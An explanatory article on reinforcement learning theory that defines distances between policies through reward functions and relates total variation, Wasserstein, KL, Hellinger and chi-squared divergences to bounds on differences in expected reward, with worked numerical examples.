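# Distances between policies defined by a reward function, and the learning guarantees they give

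## What are policies, rewards and distances between distributions?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to choose actions that earn high rewards. The program follows a policy, which is a rule that gives a probability distribution over the available actions in each situation. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation, and a policy is better when its actions earn more reward.

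Much of the theory concerns pairs of policies. For example, a hospital may want to judge a new treatment rule from records of the old one, or a company may train a language model to answer questions as well as its experts do. In both cases it matters how far apart the two policies are. We can measure this with one of several standard statistical distances between probability distributions, or with a distance defined by a reward function.

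### One decision

The simplest setting, called a contextual bandit, has a single step. A context x is drawn at random from a fixed distribution D, the policy π picks an action y with probability π(y|x), and it receives a reward r(x, y). *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) models question answering this way. The context is a question, the action is an answer, and in the simplest case the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

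The value of a policy is the reward it earns on average, over both the arrival of contexts and the policy's own random choices:

J_r(π) = E[r(x, y)], with x from D and y from π(·|x).

When the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, a policy's value is its accuracy. If two questions are equally likely, and a policy answers one correctly 80% of the time and the other 60% of the time, its value is 0.7. The subscript r shows which reward the value depends on. The same policy could have a different value if its answers were scored for brevity instead of correctness.

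Regret is the value lost by using one policy instead of the best policy in a stated comparison set. If the best policy in the set scores 0.9, a policy that scores 0.7 has regret 0.2. The comparison set varies between papers. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, compare a learner with the best of all policies and add up the shortfall over every round of learning. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, compare a policy, one prompt at a time, with whichever high-reward policy the analyst chooses.

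Joshi and colleagues treat a language model's whole answer as a single action, even though the model writes it one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. This loses little compared with treating each token as a separate action, because the only randomness comes from the model's own choices and the reward usually comes only at the end.

### Many decisions

A Markov decision process describes the common case in which an action changes what happens next. At each step the process is in some state s, the policy picks an action a, a reward r(s, a) follows, and the process moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on s and a. Foster and Rakhlin stop the process after a fixed number of steps H, the horizon. Others let it run forever and multiply the reward at step t by γ^t, where the discount factor γ satisfies 0 ≤ γ < 1, so that later rewards count for less. A policy's value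 is again its expected total reward, discounted if there is a discount factor, though some authors multiply that total by a constant. Setting H = 1 or γ = 0 gives the one-step case.

A policy can trace out an enormous number of different paths through such a process, which makes its value look hard to handle. The occupancy measure gets around this. It records how often the policy visits each state-action pair, with later visits discounted. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, write it as

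μ_π(s, a) = (1 − γ) · E[ Σ_t γ^t · 1{s_t = s and a_t = a} ],

where 1{…} equals 1 if the event in the braces happens and 0 if it does not. The factor (1 − γ) makes all the entries add up to 1, so the occupancy measure is itself a probability distribution.

Value now takes one line. Laidlaw and colleagues define it (they call it the return) with the same factor (1 − γ) in front of the expected discounted total, which turns the total into a weighted average of the rewards at the different steps. The reward at step t is the sum, over all state-action pairs, of 1{s_t = s and a_t = a} · r(s, a), since exactly one of those indicators is 1. Put that into the discounted total, multiply by (1 − γ), take the expectation and collect the terms for each pair. Each r(s, a) ends up multiplied by the frequency with which the policy visits that pair:

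J_r(π) = Σ μ_π(s, a) · r(s, a), summing over all pairs (s, a).

This is the inner product of μ and r, the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. The policy and its environment affect it only through μ, while r alone specifies what is desirable.

Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9, and a robot spends its first step walking from a corridor into a greenhouse and every later step watering plants. The pair (corridor, walk) has occupancy 0.1 and the pair (greenhouse, water) has occupancy 0.9. If watering has reward 1 and walking has reward 0, the value is 0.9. If walking instead has reward −2, the value is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, which we can compute from the same occupancies without running the robot again.

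Papers scale occupancy measures differently. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) leaves out the factor (1 − γ), so its occupancy measures add up to 1/(1 − γ), and the watering robot's value, with no penalty for walking, is its discounted total of 9 instead of 0.9. *Compositional Planning for Logically Constrained Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes* (2024) uses a fixed number of steps, H, with no discount, and keeps a separate table of visit probabilities for each step. The inner product with the reward gives the value in every version, but an error bound from one convention can be off by a factor of 1/(1 − γ) or H in another, so it helps to check which convention a bound uses.

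The occupancy measure also determines the policy, except in states the policy never visits, where the occupancy is zero. In any other state s, dividing μ(s, a) by the total occupancy of s gives the probability of a in s, as *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, a blog post about a paper of the same name, explains that with finitely many states and actions, the achievable occupancy measures form a flat-sided solid whose corners belong to deterministic policies. Each reward is a linear function on that solid, so finding the best policy means going as far as possible in the direction set by the reward.

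In the one-step setting, the occupancy of a pair (x, y) is D(x) · π(y|x). The context distribution D is the same for every policy, so two policies' occupancy measures differ only because the policies choose actions differently. Over many steps, the measures can also differ because the policies reach different states.

### Metrics, pseudometrics and four divergences

A metric is a distance that is symmetric, obeys the triangle inequality (going from A to C by way of B is never shorter than going direct), and is zero only between an object and itself. A pseudometric has the first two properties but can also be zero between different objects. For example, difference in altitude is a pseudometric on towns, because two towns 400 metres above sea level are at distance zero even if they are on different continents. This distance is useful for calibrating a barometer but not for planning a drive.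 A reward function defines a distance between policies in much the same way.

Distances between whole distributions capture more differences. Four are used throughout learning theory. The definitions below are equivalent to those in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (2019). P and Q are two distributions over the same outcomes, with probabilities p and q, and all logarithms are natural. The numerical examples compare a coin that lands heads with probability 0.6, a fair coin, and a coin that always lands heads.

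| Measure | Formula | P = 0.6 coin, Q = fair | P = fair, Q = 0.6 coin | P = always heads, Q = fair | P = fair, Q = always heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation (TV) | ½ Σ \|p − q\| | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Squared Hellinger | Σ (√p − √q)² | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.586 | 0.586 |
| KL divergence | Σ p · ln(p/q) | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.693 | infinite |
| Chi-squared | Σ (p − q)²/q | 0.040 | 0.042 | 1.000 | infinite |

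The first column of numbers is easy to check by hand. The 0.6 coin and the fair coin differ by 0.1 on heads and 0.1 on tails, so TV is half the sum, or 0.1. KL is 0.6 · ln(1.2) + 0.4 · ln(0.8) ≈ 0.109 − 0.089 = 0.020. For squared Hellinger distance, the square roots of 0.6 and 0.4 differ from the square root of 0.5 by about 0.067 and 0.075, and the squares of these differences add up to 0.010. Chi-squared is 0.01/0.5 + 0.01/0.5 = 0.04.

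Total variation (TV) is the largest gap between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one event. It also measures how well one can guess which distribution a sample came from. Suppose a friend picks the 0.6 coin or the fair coin with equal chance, flips it once and shows the result. The best strategy is to guess the 0.6 coin on heads and the fair coin on tails. It is wrong 45% of the time, which is (1 − TV)/2 with TV = 0.1. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) states the general result that the error of the best possible test depends only on TV.

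KL divergence is the average, over outcomes from P, of the logarithm of p/q. Chi-squared is the variance of the same ratio p/q over outcomes from Q, so a few outcomes that are far more common under P than under Q can dominate it. Both depend on the order of the two distributions. The KL figures for the 0.6 coin and the fair coin differ only in the fourth decimal place, 0.0201 against 0.0204, but the last two columns show how bad it can get: if P can produce an outcome that Q rules out, KL and chi-squared are infinite. This is why they go by the name of divergences and not of metrics. Total variation is a true metric. So is the Hellinger distance, though only before squaring; the squared version breaks the triangle inequality. (Some authors also put a factor of one half in front of squared Hellinger, which halves every number in that row.)

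The four distances satisfy TV² ≤ squared Hellinger ≤ KL ≤ chi-squared. Foster and Rakhlin prove the first two inequalities, and *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* gives the third. For the 0.6 coin against the fair one, the four values are 0.0100, 0.0101, 0.0201 and 0.0400. Because of this ordering, a small chi-squared forces the others to be small, but a small TV does not force KL to be small. If P is a coin that lands tails once in a thousand flips and Q is a coin that never does, TV is 0.001 and KL is infinite.

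In the one-step setting, we can apply any of these distances to two policies by comparing their action distributions in each context and averaging over contexts. With many steps, we can compare the policies' occupancy measures directly.

### Learning from a sample

A learner has a sample of m contexts, with the action that some policy took in each, rather than the distributions P and Q themselves. Maximum likelihood is the standard way to fit a policy to such data. From a class of candidates Π, it picks the policy π that makes the observed actions most probable, which is the one with the largest product π(y₁|x₁) · π(y₂|x₂) · … · π(y_m|x_m). Taking logarithms shows that this is the same as minimising the log loss, the sum of −ln π(y|x) over the sample. Joshi and colleagues point out that developers do this when they fine-tune a language model on pairs of prompts and good answers.

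Suppose 100 coin flips give 60 heads, and the only candidates are the 0.6 coin and the fair coin. The 0.6 coin makes that sequence about 7.5 times as probable, so maximum likelihood picks it. The logarithm of 7.5 is about 2.01, which is 100 times the KL divergence in the table. Foster and Rakhlin show that when the true distribution is among the candidates, an assumption called realizability, a candidate's expected extra log loss per example equals the KL divergence from the truth to that candidate. Maximum likelihood therefore minimizes a noisy estimate of this divergence.

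Because of this noise, a sample can mislead the learner. If the coin is fair, maximum likelihood will still choose the 0.6 coin about 14% of the time after 100 flips, and about 2% of the time after 400. Guarantees in learning theory therefore relate the sample size m to an error ε and a failure probability δ, which allows for unlucky samples. In the form that Joshi and colleagues use, for any ε and δ there is a sample size beyond which, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy's value is no more than ε below the demonstrator's. A method is better if it needs a smaller sample to meet this guarantee.

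For maximum likelihood with a finite class and realizability, Foster and Rakhlin give a bound on the expected squared Hellinger distance between the fitted distribution and the true one. Up to a constant, it is at most

ln|Π| / m,

where |Π| is the number of candidates. The logarithm is what makes this useful. It is 6.9 for a thousand candidates and 13.8 for a million, so squaring the number of candidates only doubles the data one needs. For a neural network the logarithm behaves like a parameter count: a network with N parameters of 32 bits each has at most 2^(32N) settings, and the logarithm of that is below 32N.

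The dependence on m is also favorable. An error that shrinks like 1/m takes ten times the data to fall tenfold, while in many other problems the error shrinks only like 1/√m and takes a hundred times the data. But the bound concerns distributions and doesn't involve a reward, so showing that a small Hellinger distance implies a small loss of value takes a further argument.

### Proxy rewards and reference policies

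The reward in the formula is usually not the one people care about, though the discussion so far assumes it is. A proxy reward is the reward available for training or measurement, while the true reward is the one people care about. In an example from *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, a school wants its pupils to understand the material but can observe only their grades. Laidlaw and colleagues study a traffic simulator in which average speed is a proxy for total commuting time. For Huang and colleagues, the proxy is a reward model, which is trained to score a language model's answers, and the true reward might be whether a proof is correct or a reply is helpful.

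A reference policy is a trusted starting policy against which a trained policy is compared to measure how far it has moved. In the traffic simulator, it is a standard model of human driving. For a language model, it is usually the model before it was optimised against the proxy. The evidence for a proxy normally comes from the reference policy's behaviour. For example, high average speed goes with short commutes when ordinary people are driving. This is good evidence that speed is a suitable proxy in the situations ordinary drivers get into, but very little evidence that it is suitable elsewhere.

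## How does a reward function define a distance between policies?

A simple way to measure how far a policy has moved from its reference is to compare their values. Under a reward r, the value distance between two policies π and π' is

d_r(π, π') = |J_r(π) − J_r(π')|.

Suppose a language model answers one question, and its possible answers fall into four kinds: short and correct, long and correct, wrong, and harmful. The reward is 1 for a correct answer of either length and 0 for anything else, so a policy's value is again its accuracy.

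| | Short correct | Long correct | Wrong | Harmful | Value | Value distance from π1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | | |
| π1 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.95 | 0 |
| π2 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.95 | 0 |
| π3 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| π4 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 |

Compared with π1, π2 mostly gives long answers instead of short ones, π3 is wrong half the time, and π4 gives harmful answers in place of wrong ones. Under this reward, only π3 is at a nonzero distance from π1.

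The value distance is a pseudometric. It is symmetric because |a − b| = |b − a|, and it is zero between a policy and itself. For the triangle inequality, take a third policy π'' and write

J_r(π) − J_r(π'') = [J_r(π) − J_r(π')] + [J_r(π') − J_r(π'')].

The absolute value of a sum is at most the sum of the absolute values, so d_r(π, π'') ≤ d_r(π, π') + d_r(π', π''). For example, if two models are each within 0.02 of an expert's accuracy, we know without comparing them directly that their accuracies differ by at most 0.04. But d_r is not a metric, because π1, π2 and π4 are different policies at distance zero from each other.

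Zero distances like these are normal. Value is a linear function of the occupancy measure, so, as *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* points out, a policy can move in some directions without changing its value. In the four-answer example, a policy has value 0.95 if it gives the two correct answers a total probability of 0.95 and the other two a total of 0.05, however it divides each total. These policies form a long, thin rectangle inside the set of all policies, and the value distance between any two of them is zero.

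### Constants, scale and sign

If every run lasts equally long, as with a fixed horizon or an endless discounted process, adding a constant to the reward shifts every policy's value by the same amount and leaves value distances unchanged. In a game that can end early, a bonus for every step favours policies that prolong the game. Multiplying the reward by a number c multiplies every distance by |c|. If the example's reward were 100 for a correct answer, π3 would be 45 away from π1 instead of 0.45, so a value distance means little without the range of the reward.

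With many steps, there are less obvious changes that leave the distances alone. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, consider rewards that may also depend on the next state, and list every change to a reward that keeps the ordering of policies by value. There are three, and one can combine them:

- multiplying the reward by a positive number;
- potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s', where Φ is any function of the state;
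- changing how the reward depends on the next state while keeping its average for each state-action pair.

Potential shaping shifts every policy's value by the same amount. Along any path, each step's discounted γΦ(s') cancels the −Φ(s) of the following step, leaving only −Φ of the starting state, which no policy can influence. The third change does not affect value. Of the three changes, only scaling alters a value distance.

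Skalse and colleagues wanted this list to measure the distance between two reward functions, whereas a value distance holds the reward fixed and compares policies. Other distances compare states. For example, under a bisimulation metric, two states are close when they give similar rewards and lead to similar states (*Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, 2026).

Losing the sign of the reward is more serious, because r and −r define the same value distance but rank all policies in opposite orders. For example, π3 is 0.45 worse than π1 under r and 0.45 better under −r. Someone who knew every value distance but not the reward could not tell which of the two policies is better.

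That person would know almost everything else, though. The two policies farthest apart must be a best one and a worst one. The distance from either of them to any other policy fixes that policy's place on the line between them. Apart from a constant, the person would not know only which end of the line is the best policy and which is the worst.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) found a similar ambiguity in inferring what people want from what they do. They describe a person by a reward and a planner, a rule that turns any reward into a policy. If a planner turns R into some policy, an opposite planner turns −R into the same policy. For example, a chess player who loses every game may be a bad player who wants to win or a good player who wants to lose. They argue that preferring simple explanations does not help,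 because the reversed explanation is about as simple as the original. The observer needs an assumption that does not come from the behaviour.

If the demonstrator π_E is the best policy in the comparison set, the value distance d_r(π_E, π) equals J_r(π_E) − J_r(π), the regret of the learner's policy π. Ramponi, He and colleagues (2023) assume such an optimal expert in *On Imitation in Mean-Field Games*. If the demonstrator is good but not the best, a small distance still guarantees that the learner is not much worse, but a large one could mean that the learner is much better. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) avoid this problem in *Of Moments and Matching* by dropping the absolute value and using J_r(π_E) − J_r(π), which they call the imitation gap.

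### Comparing policies context by context

Suppose half of a clinic's patients need drug A and half need drug B. One policy gives everybody A, the other gives everybody B, and the reward is 1 for the right drug and 0 for the wrong one. Both policies have value 0.5, so their value distance is 0, even though they get different rewards for every patient.

The per-context reward distance picks up this difference. Write r(x, π) for the average reward that π earns in context x, which is the sum of π(y|x) · r(x, y) over actions y. The distance is the root mean square of the gap:

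D_r(π, π') = √( E[ (r(x, π) − r(x, π'))² ] ), with x from D.

In the clinic, the gap is +1 for half the patients and −1 for the other half. Every squared gap is 1, so the per-context distance is 1, the largest possible for rewards between 0 and 1.

This distance is never smaller than the value distance. Let Δ(x) be the gap in context x. The average of Δ is J_r(π) − J_r(π'), and the mean square of any quantity is the square of its mean plus its variance. Hence

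D_r(π, π')² = d_r(π, π')² + Var(Δ),

and a variance cannot be negative. The two distances are equal exactly when the gap is the same in every context. In the four-answer example there is only one context, so they agree. The clinic is the opposite extreme, where the mean is 0 and the variance is 1. The per-context distance is also a pseudometric: a root mean square is a kind of Euclidean length, and it obeys the triangle inequality for the same reason that ordinary length does.

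The variance term matters for two reasons. First, the mix of contexts may change. If 60% of next year's patients need drug A, the two policies will have values 0.6 and 0.4, and the value distance will rise from 0 to 0.2. Second, a sample may have the wrong mix by chance. In a file of 100 patients, 55 of whom need A, the first policy looks 0.1 better even though there is no difference on average. This kind of sampling error can be much smaller when the per-context distance between the two policies is small.

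In *Offline Multi-Action Policy Learning*, Zhou, Athey and Wager (2018) introduced a version of this distance for learning from samples. They start with a set of observed contexts and a score for each action in each context. In their application, the score estimates the action's reward. They square the difference between two policies' scores in each context, add up the squares, divide by the largest such sum for any two policies in the class, and take the square root. The result lies between 0 and 1. They note that it is a pseudometric, because two policies that agree on every observed context are at distance zero even if they differ elsewhere.

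Zhou and colleagues also use the Hamming distance, which is the share of observed contexts in which two policies choose different actions. It ignores the actions' rewards. Suppose two treatment rules disagree about 30% of patients, but both treatments work equally well for each of those patients. The rules' Hamming distance is 0.3 and their per-context reward distance is 0. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and each policy picks a single action per context, the squared gap is at most 1 where the policies disagree and 0 where they agree, so D_r is at most the square root of the Hamming distance, or about 0.55 in this example. Zhou and colleagues prove a related result, that if n policies are enough to have one within Hamming distance ε² of every policy in a class, n policies are also enough to have one within reward distance ε of every policy in the class.

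Over many steps, the two policies reach different states, so there is no shared distribution D to average over, and one has to choose whose states to use. *RevengeBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can reconstruct a game-playing program by watching it play, always uses states from the original program's games. Otherwise a copy could look accurate by steering into positions where the right move is easy to guess. The benchmark compares the copy's actions with the original's using a distance designed by hand, rather than by reward. In BattleSnake, where an action is a direction, two actions are either the same or different, while in poker two raises can be nearly equal.

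### Distances over a class of rewards

Both distances so far depend on one reward, and someone who does not know the true reward may still know something about it. Let R be a set of rewards that might be the true one. The reward-class distance is the largest value distance over the set:

d_R(π, π') = sup over r in R of |J_r(π) − J_r(π')|.

(The supremum, "sup", is the maximum when there is one and otherwise the smallest number that no member exceeds.) If the true reward is in R, then the true difference in value is at most d_R. Statisticians call a distance of this form an integral probability metric. Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues (2009), in *On Integral Probability Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary Classification*, point out that it is a pseudometric for any class of functions. The triangle inequality holds because, for every r in R, d_r(π, π'') ≤ d_r(π, π') + d_r(π', π'') ≤ d_R(π,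 π') + d_R(π', π''), so the same upper bound holds for the supremum over r, which is d_R(π, π'').

Enlarging R never decreases the distance. If R contains a single reward, d_R is the value distance. Adding −r to a class that already contains r does not change the distance. Neither does adding weighted averages of rewards in the class, because the gap between two policies under an average of two rewards is at most the larger of their gaps under the two rewards separately. For example, two policies that are close under an accuracy reward and under a politeness reward are also close under every weighted average of those rewards.

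**Linear rewards.** Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of known features, r(s, a) = w · f(s, a), where the vector f might record whether an answer is correct and how long it is. Let F(π) be the average of f under the policy's occupancy measure. Then J_r(π) = w · F(π), and the gap between two policies is |w · (F(π) − F(π'))|. If the weights can be any vector of length at most 1, the largest gap comes from pointing w along the difference, and

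d_R(π, π') = ‖F(π) − F(π')‖,

the ordinary Euclidean distance between average features. *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization* (2016) also covers a version in which the weights are non-negative and add up to 1. In that case the distance is the largest gap on any one feature.

Matching average features means comparing a few averages instead of two distributions over perhaps billions of state-action pairs. It also lets us choose which aspects of behaviour have to match, which jessicat (2016) proposed for programs that imitate people in *Selective similarity metrics for imitation*. But the result depends heavily on the choice of features. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016) points out that when the class of reward functions is too narrow, these methods generally fail to recover behaviour like the expert's unless the features are designed very carefully.

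**Lipschitz rewards.** Sometimes we cannot list the features but can say which outcomes are similar. Let ρ(z, z') be a distance between outcomes, where an outcome is a state-action pair or a context with its action. A reward is Lipschitz (with constant 1) if |r(z) − r(z')| ≤ ρ(z, z') for all pairs, so similar outcomes have similar rewards. The distance over all such rewards is the Wasserstein distance, also known as the earth mover's distance. We can picture one policy's distribution over outcomes as piles of earth and the other's as the piles we want. Moving an amount m of earth from z to z' takes m · ρ(z, z') units of work, and the Wasserstein distance is the least total work needed to turn the first piles into the second.

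One direction of this equality is easy. When a plan moves probability from z to z', the reward attached to that probability changes by at most ρ(z, z'), so the total change in average reward is at most the cost of the plan. This holds for every plan, including the one with the lowest cost. The harder direction, that the largest gap over Lipschitz rewards reaches this lowest cost, is the Kantorovich–Rubinstein theorem.

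**All rewards between 0 and 1.** Now suppose we know nothing about the reward except its range. Let p and q be the two policies' distributions over outcomes. The gap is the sum of (p − q) · r, and the reward that makes it largest is 1 wherever p exceeds q and 0 everywhere else. The gap is then the sum of p − q over the outcomes where it is positive. Since p and q both add up to 1, the positive differences and the negative ones have the same total size, so each is half of Σ |p − q|. Hence

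sup over r with values in [0, 1] of |J_r(π) − J_r(π')| = ½ Σ |p − q| = TV(p, q).

Total variation is therefore also a reward-based distance, with every bounded reward in its class. *Approximate Policy Iteration with Bisimulation Metrics* (2022) describes it as the special case of the Wasserstein distance in which any two different outcomes are at distance 1. With that ρ, a reward is Lipschitz if its highest and lowest values differ by at most 1. Adding a suitable constant brings such a reward into the range from 0 to 1 without changing any value distance.

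The table gives the distances from π1 in the four-answer example under four classes. The linear class has one feature for correctness and another that equals 1 for a long correct answer and 0 otherwise. For the Lipschitz class, the two kinds of correct answer are 0.1 apart and every other pair is 1 apart.

| Class of rewards | π1 to π2 | π1 to π3 | π1 to π4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0 | 0.45 | 0 |
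| Linear in correctness and length | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Lipschitz | 0.085 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| All rewards in [0, 1] | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

The length feature separates π2 from π1, but neither feature separates π4 from π1, because neither measures harm. The Lipschitz class separates all the policies and treats a change of length as minor, but its distances are reliable only if ρ is well chosen. If harmful answers were 5 away from all the others, the distance from π1 to π4 would be 0.25 instead of 0.05. The class of all bounded rewards, which gives total variation, doesn't require a choice of ρ. It makes π2 the farthest policy from π1, because total variation protects against every bounded reward, including one that is high only for short correct answers, whether or not anyone holds that reward.

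Papers scale TV differently when they state the identity. Sriperumbudur and colleagues let the reward range from −1 to 1 and define total variation as Σ |p − q|, which doubles both sides. Zweig and Bruna (2020), in *Provably Efficient Third-Person Imitation from Offline Observation*, apply the same convention to occupancy measures, but their formula omits a factor of 1 − γ between the occupancies and the discounted total reward. The omission doesn't affect which policy they choose as closest, but it does affect the size of the guarantee. When γ = 0.99, a given difference in occupancy allows a gap in total reward 100 times as large as the formula gives. Ramponi and colleagues use the form for a fixed horizon and rewards from −1 to 1 that may change from step to step, where the largest value gap is the sum over steps of Σ |μ_n − μ'_n|, and μ_n and μ'_n are the two policies' visit probabilities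 at step n.

A large class of rewards also makes the distance harder to estimate. Suppose outcomes are continuous, such as the position of a robot arm, and we draw two samples from the same distribution. The samples will have no points in common, so some bounded reward is 1 on every point of one sample and 0 on every point of the other. The estimated total variation distance is therefore 1, however large the samples are, although the true distance is 0. The Lipschitz condition prevents this because it doesn't let a reward jump from 1 to 0 between neighbouring points. Sriperumbudur and colleagues show that one can estimate the Wasserstein distance by solving a linear program whose unknowns are the rewards at the sampled points, and that under mild conditions the estimate converges to the true distance.

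They also prove that KL divergence, squared Hellinger distance and chi-squared divergence are not reward-class distances for any class R of rewards. These three and total variation are all φ-divergences, which average some function of the ratio p/q. Apart from trivial cases, total variation and its multiples are the only φ-divergences that equal the largest gap in expected reward over some class of rewards. One trivial case is the class of all rewards, with no bound on their size. The distance between any two different distributions is then infinite, because we can scale up a reward that separates them without limit. The other three divergences can be related to reward only through inequalities.

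### Distances between whole behaviours

The Wasserstein distance can also compare policies by their whole runs. In *Learning to Score Behaviors for Guided Policy Optimization*, Pacchiano, Parker-Holder and colleagues (2019) summarise each run by a chosen feature, such as the final state, the list of actions or the total reward. Each policy gives a probability distribution over these summaries, and the distance between two policies measures how much probability must be moved, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. They prefer this to KL divergence partly because many different runs can have the same summary, which makes the ratio of probabilities in KL hard to compute or undefined.

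If the summary is the total reward, this distance is at least the value distance and can be much larger. A policy that always earns 5 and a policy that earns 0 or 10 with equal probability have the same value, but their distributions of total reward are 5 apart. That difference may matter a great deal to a gambler or an insurer.

Computing the distance also produces a reward. The function that attains the largest gap gives high scores to behaviour that is common under one policy and rare under the other. Pacchiano and colleagues add this score to the task's own reward to draw one policy towards another or push it away. They also use the distance to limit how far each training update can move the policy. For the case where the summary counts visits to each state, they prove a guarantee about a common way to predict an updated policy's value, which assumes that it visits the same states as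 the old policy. If the two policies are within δ of each other, the true value falls short of the prediction by at most δ · ε, where ε is the largest amount by which any single action is better or worse than the old policy's average.

The method did better than a standard algorithm that limits updates by KL divergence on all six simulated control tasks tested, with five random seeds each. In these tests the method summarised behaviour as the list of actions, which the standard algorithm also compares. The result is therefore evidence for using the Wasserstein distance instead of KL on these tasks, but not for using richer summaries of behaviour.

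## What do KL divergence and total variation say about differences in reward?

KL divergence, squared Hellinger distance and chi-squared divergence each bound the difference in value between two policies, although none of them equals the largest reward gap over any class of rewards. Each bound multiplies a measure of the reward's size or spread by a function of the divergence. The bounds differ mainly in what they assume about the reward.

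For a single decision, let P and Q be the distributions over context-action pairs that π and π' produce, with probabilities p and q. The value distance is then |E_P[r] − E_Q[r]|. Because the distribution of contexts is the same for both policies, each divergence between P and Q is the average over contexts of the divergence between the policies' action distributions.

### Bounds for one decision

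Total variation needs only a bounded reward. It is the largest gap over rewards between 0 and 1, so for a reward between a and b, rescaling gives

d_r(π, π') ≤ (b − a) · TV(P, Q).

If the reward lies between 0 and 10 and the total variation distance between two policies is 0.05, their expected rewards differ by at most 0.5. Some reward function in that range attains this bound, so a tighter one requires knowing more about the reward.

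Pinsker's inequality, TV ≤ √(KL/2), turns this into a bound on KL:

d_r(π, π') ≤ (b − a) · √(KL/2).

*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) uses this form to bound how much more reward a language model can get than its reference policy. TV is symmetric, so the inequality holds for KL in either order, and we can use whichever KL is smaller.

A bounded reward is often too much to assume. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, points out that most reward models can output any number at all, because their last layer is linear. A different route to KL, the Donsker–Varadhan formula, replaces the range of the reward with a condition on its tails. Take any function f of the outcome and define a new distribution with probabilities q · e^f / E_Q[e^f]. The KL divergence from P to this new distribution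 cannot be negative, and writing it out gives

E_P[f] ≤ KL(P‖Q) + ln E_Q[e^f].

(The formula itself adds that f = ln(p/q) gives equality.) Now put f = λ(r − E_Q[r]) for some λ > 0:

λ · (E_P[r] − E_Q[r]) ≤ KL(P‖Q) + ln E_Q[e^{λ(r − E_Q[r])}].

A reward is sub-Gaussian under Q, with parameter σ, if the last term is at most λ²σ²/2 for every λ, positive or negative. Roughly, its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Dividing by λ and choosing the best value, λ = √(2KL)/σ, leaves

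d_r(π, π') ≤ σ · √(2 · KL(P‖Q)),

where the same argument for −r supplies the absolute value. Any reward in an interval of length b − a is sub-Gaussian with σ = (b − a)/2, and substituting that gives the Pinsker bound back. But σ can be far smaller than half the range if the second policy rarely earns extreme rewards.

The condition applies only to the second policy, which is usually the reference, so we can check it on samples we already have. Mroueh shows that if the reward has somewhat heavier tails under this policy (sub-gamma, with scale parameter c), the bound has an extra term c · KL. When KL is large, the possible gain in reward then grows in proportion to KL rather than to its square root.

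This bound is exact in one important case. If the reward is normal with standard deviation σ under both policies and the means differ by Δ, the KL divergence between the two reward distributions is Δ²/(2σ²), and the formula returns Δ. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, give an equality that needs no assumption about tails, for the policy that maximises reward minus λ times KL from the reference. (This λ is a chosen penalty.) That policy has p = q · e^{r/λ}/Z, where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1, so r = λ · ln(p/q) + λ · ln Z. Averaging under P, averaging under Q and subtracting gives

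E_P[r] − E_Q[r] = λ · [KL(P‖Q) + KL(Q‖P)].

For squared Hellinger distance, written H² below, the simplest bound comes from TV ≤ H, so a reward with range b − a has a gap of at most (b − a) · H. A sharper bound uses the size of the rewards as well. Suppose r lies between 0 and 1, and factor p − q as (√p − √q)(√p + √q). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits a sum of products by the product of two root sums of squares, gives

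|Σ (p − q) · r| ≤ √( H² · Σ r²(√p + √q)² ) ≤ √( 2 · H² · (E_P[r] + E_Q[r]) ).

The second step uses r² ≤ r and (√p + √q)² ≤ 2(p + q). *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (2021) relies on the same inequality.

The inequality is most useful when applied to errors. Replacing r with 1 − r gives a bound in terms of the two policies' error rates, e_P and e_Q. If P is a demonstrator who is always right, e_P is 0 and the inequality becomes e_Q ≤ √(2 · H² · e_Q), or e_Q ≤ 2H². With H² = 0.001, the learner's error is at most 0.002, while the simple bound gives 0.032. Under maximum likelihood, H² shrinks like 1/m with the sample size m, and for a perfect demonstrator the loss of value shrinks just as fast. If the demonstrator is wrong a tenth of the time, the bound keeps its square root and shrinks only like 1/√m.

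Chi-squared divergence brings in the variance of the reward. Multiply and divide by q, and subtract the constant E_Q[r] from the reward, which changes nothing because p − q adds up to zero:

E_P[r] − E_Q[r] = E_Q[ (p/q − 1) · (r − E_Q[r]) ].

The right-hand side is the covariance, under Q, between the probability ratio and the reward. Cauchy–Schwarz then gives

d_r(π, π') ≤ √( χ²(P‖Q) · Var_Q(r) ).

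The bound assumes that the reward has finite variance under the second (reference) policy, and that this policy has a nonzero probability of taking each action the first policy can take. The bound does not depend on the reward's range. If every action the reference policy can take has the same reward, the variance is zero. The gap in expected reward is then also zero, because a policy at finite chi-squared divergence from the reference can only take those same actions.

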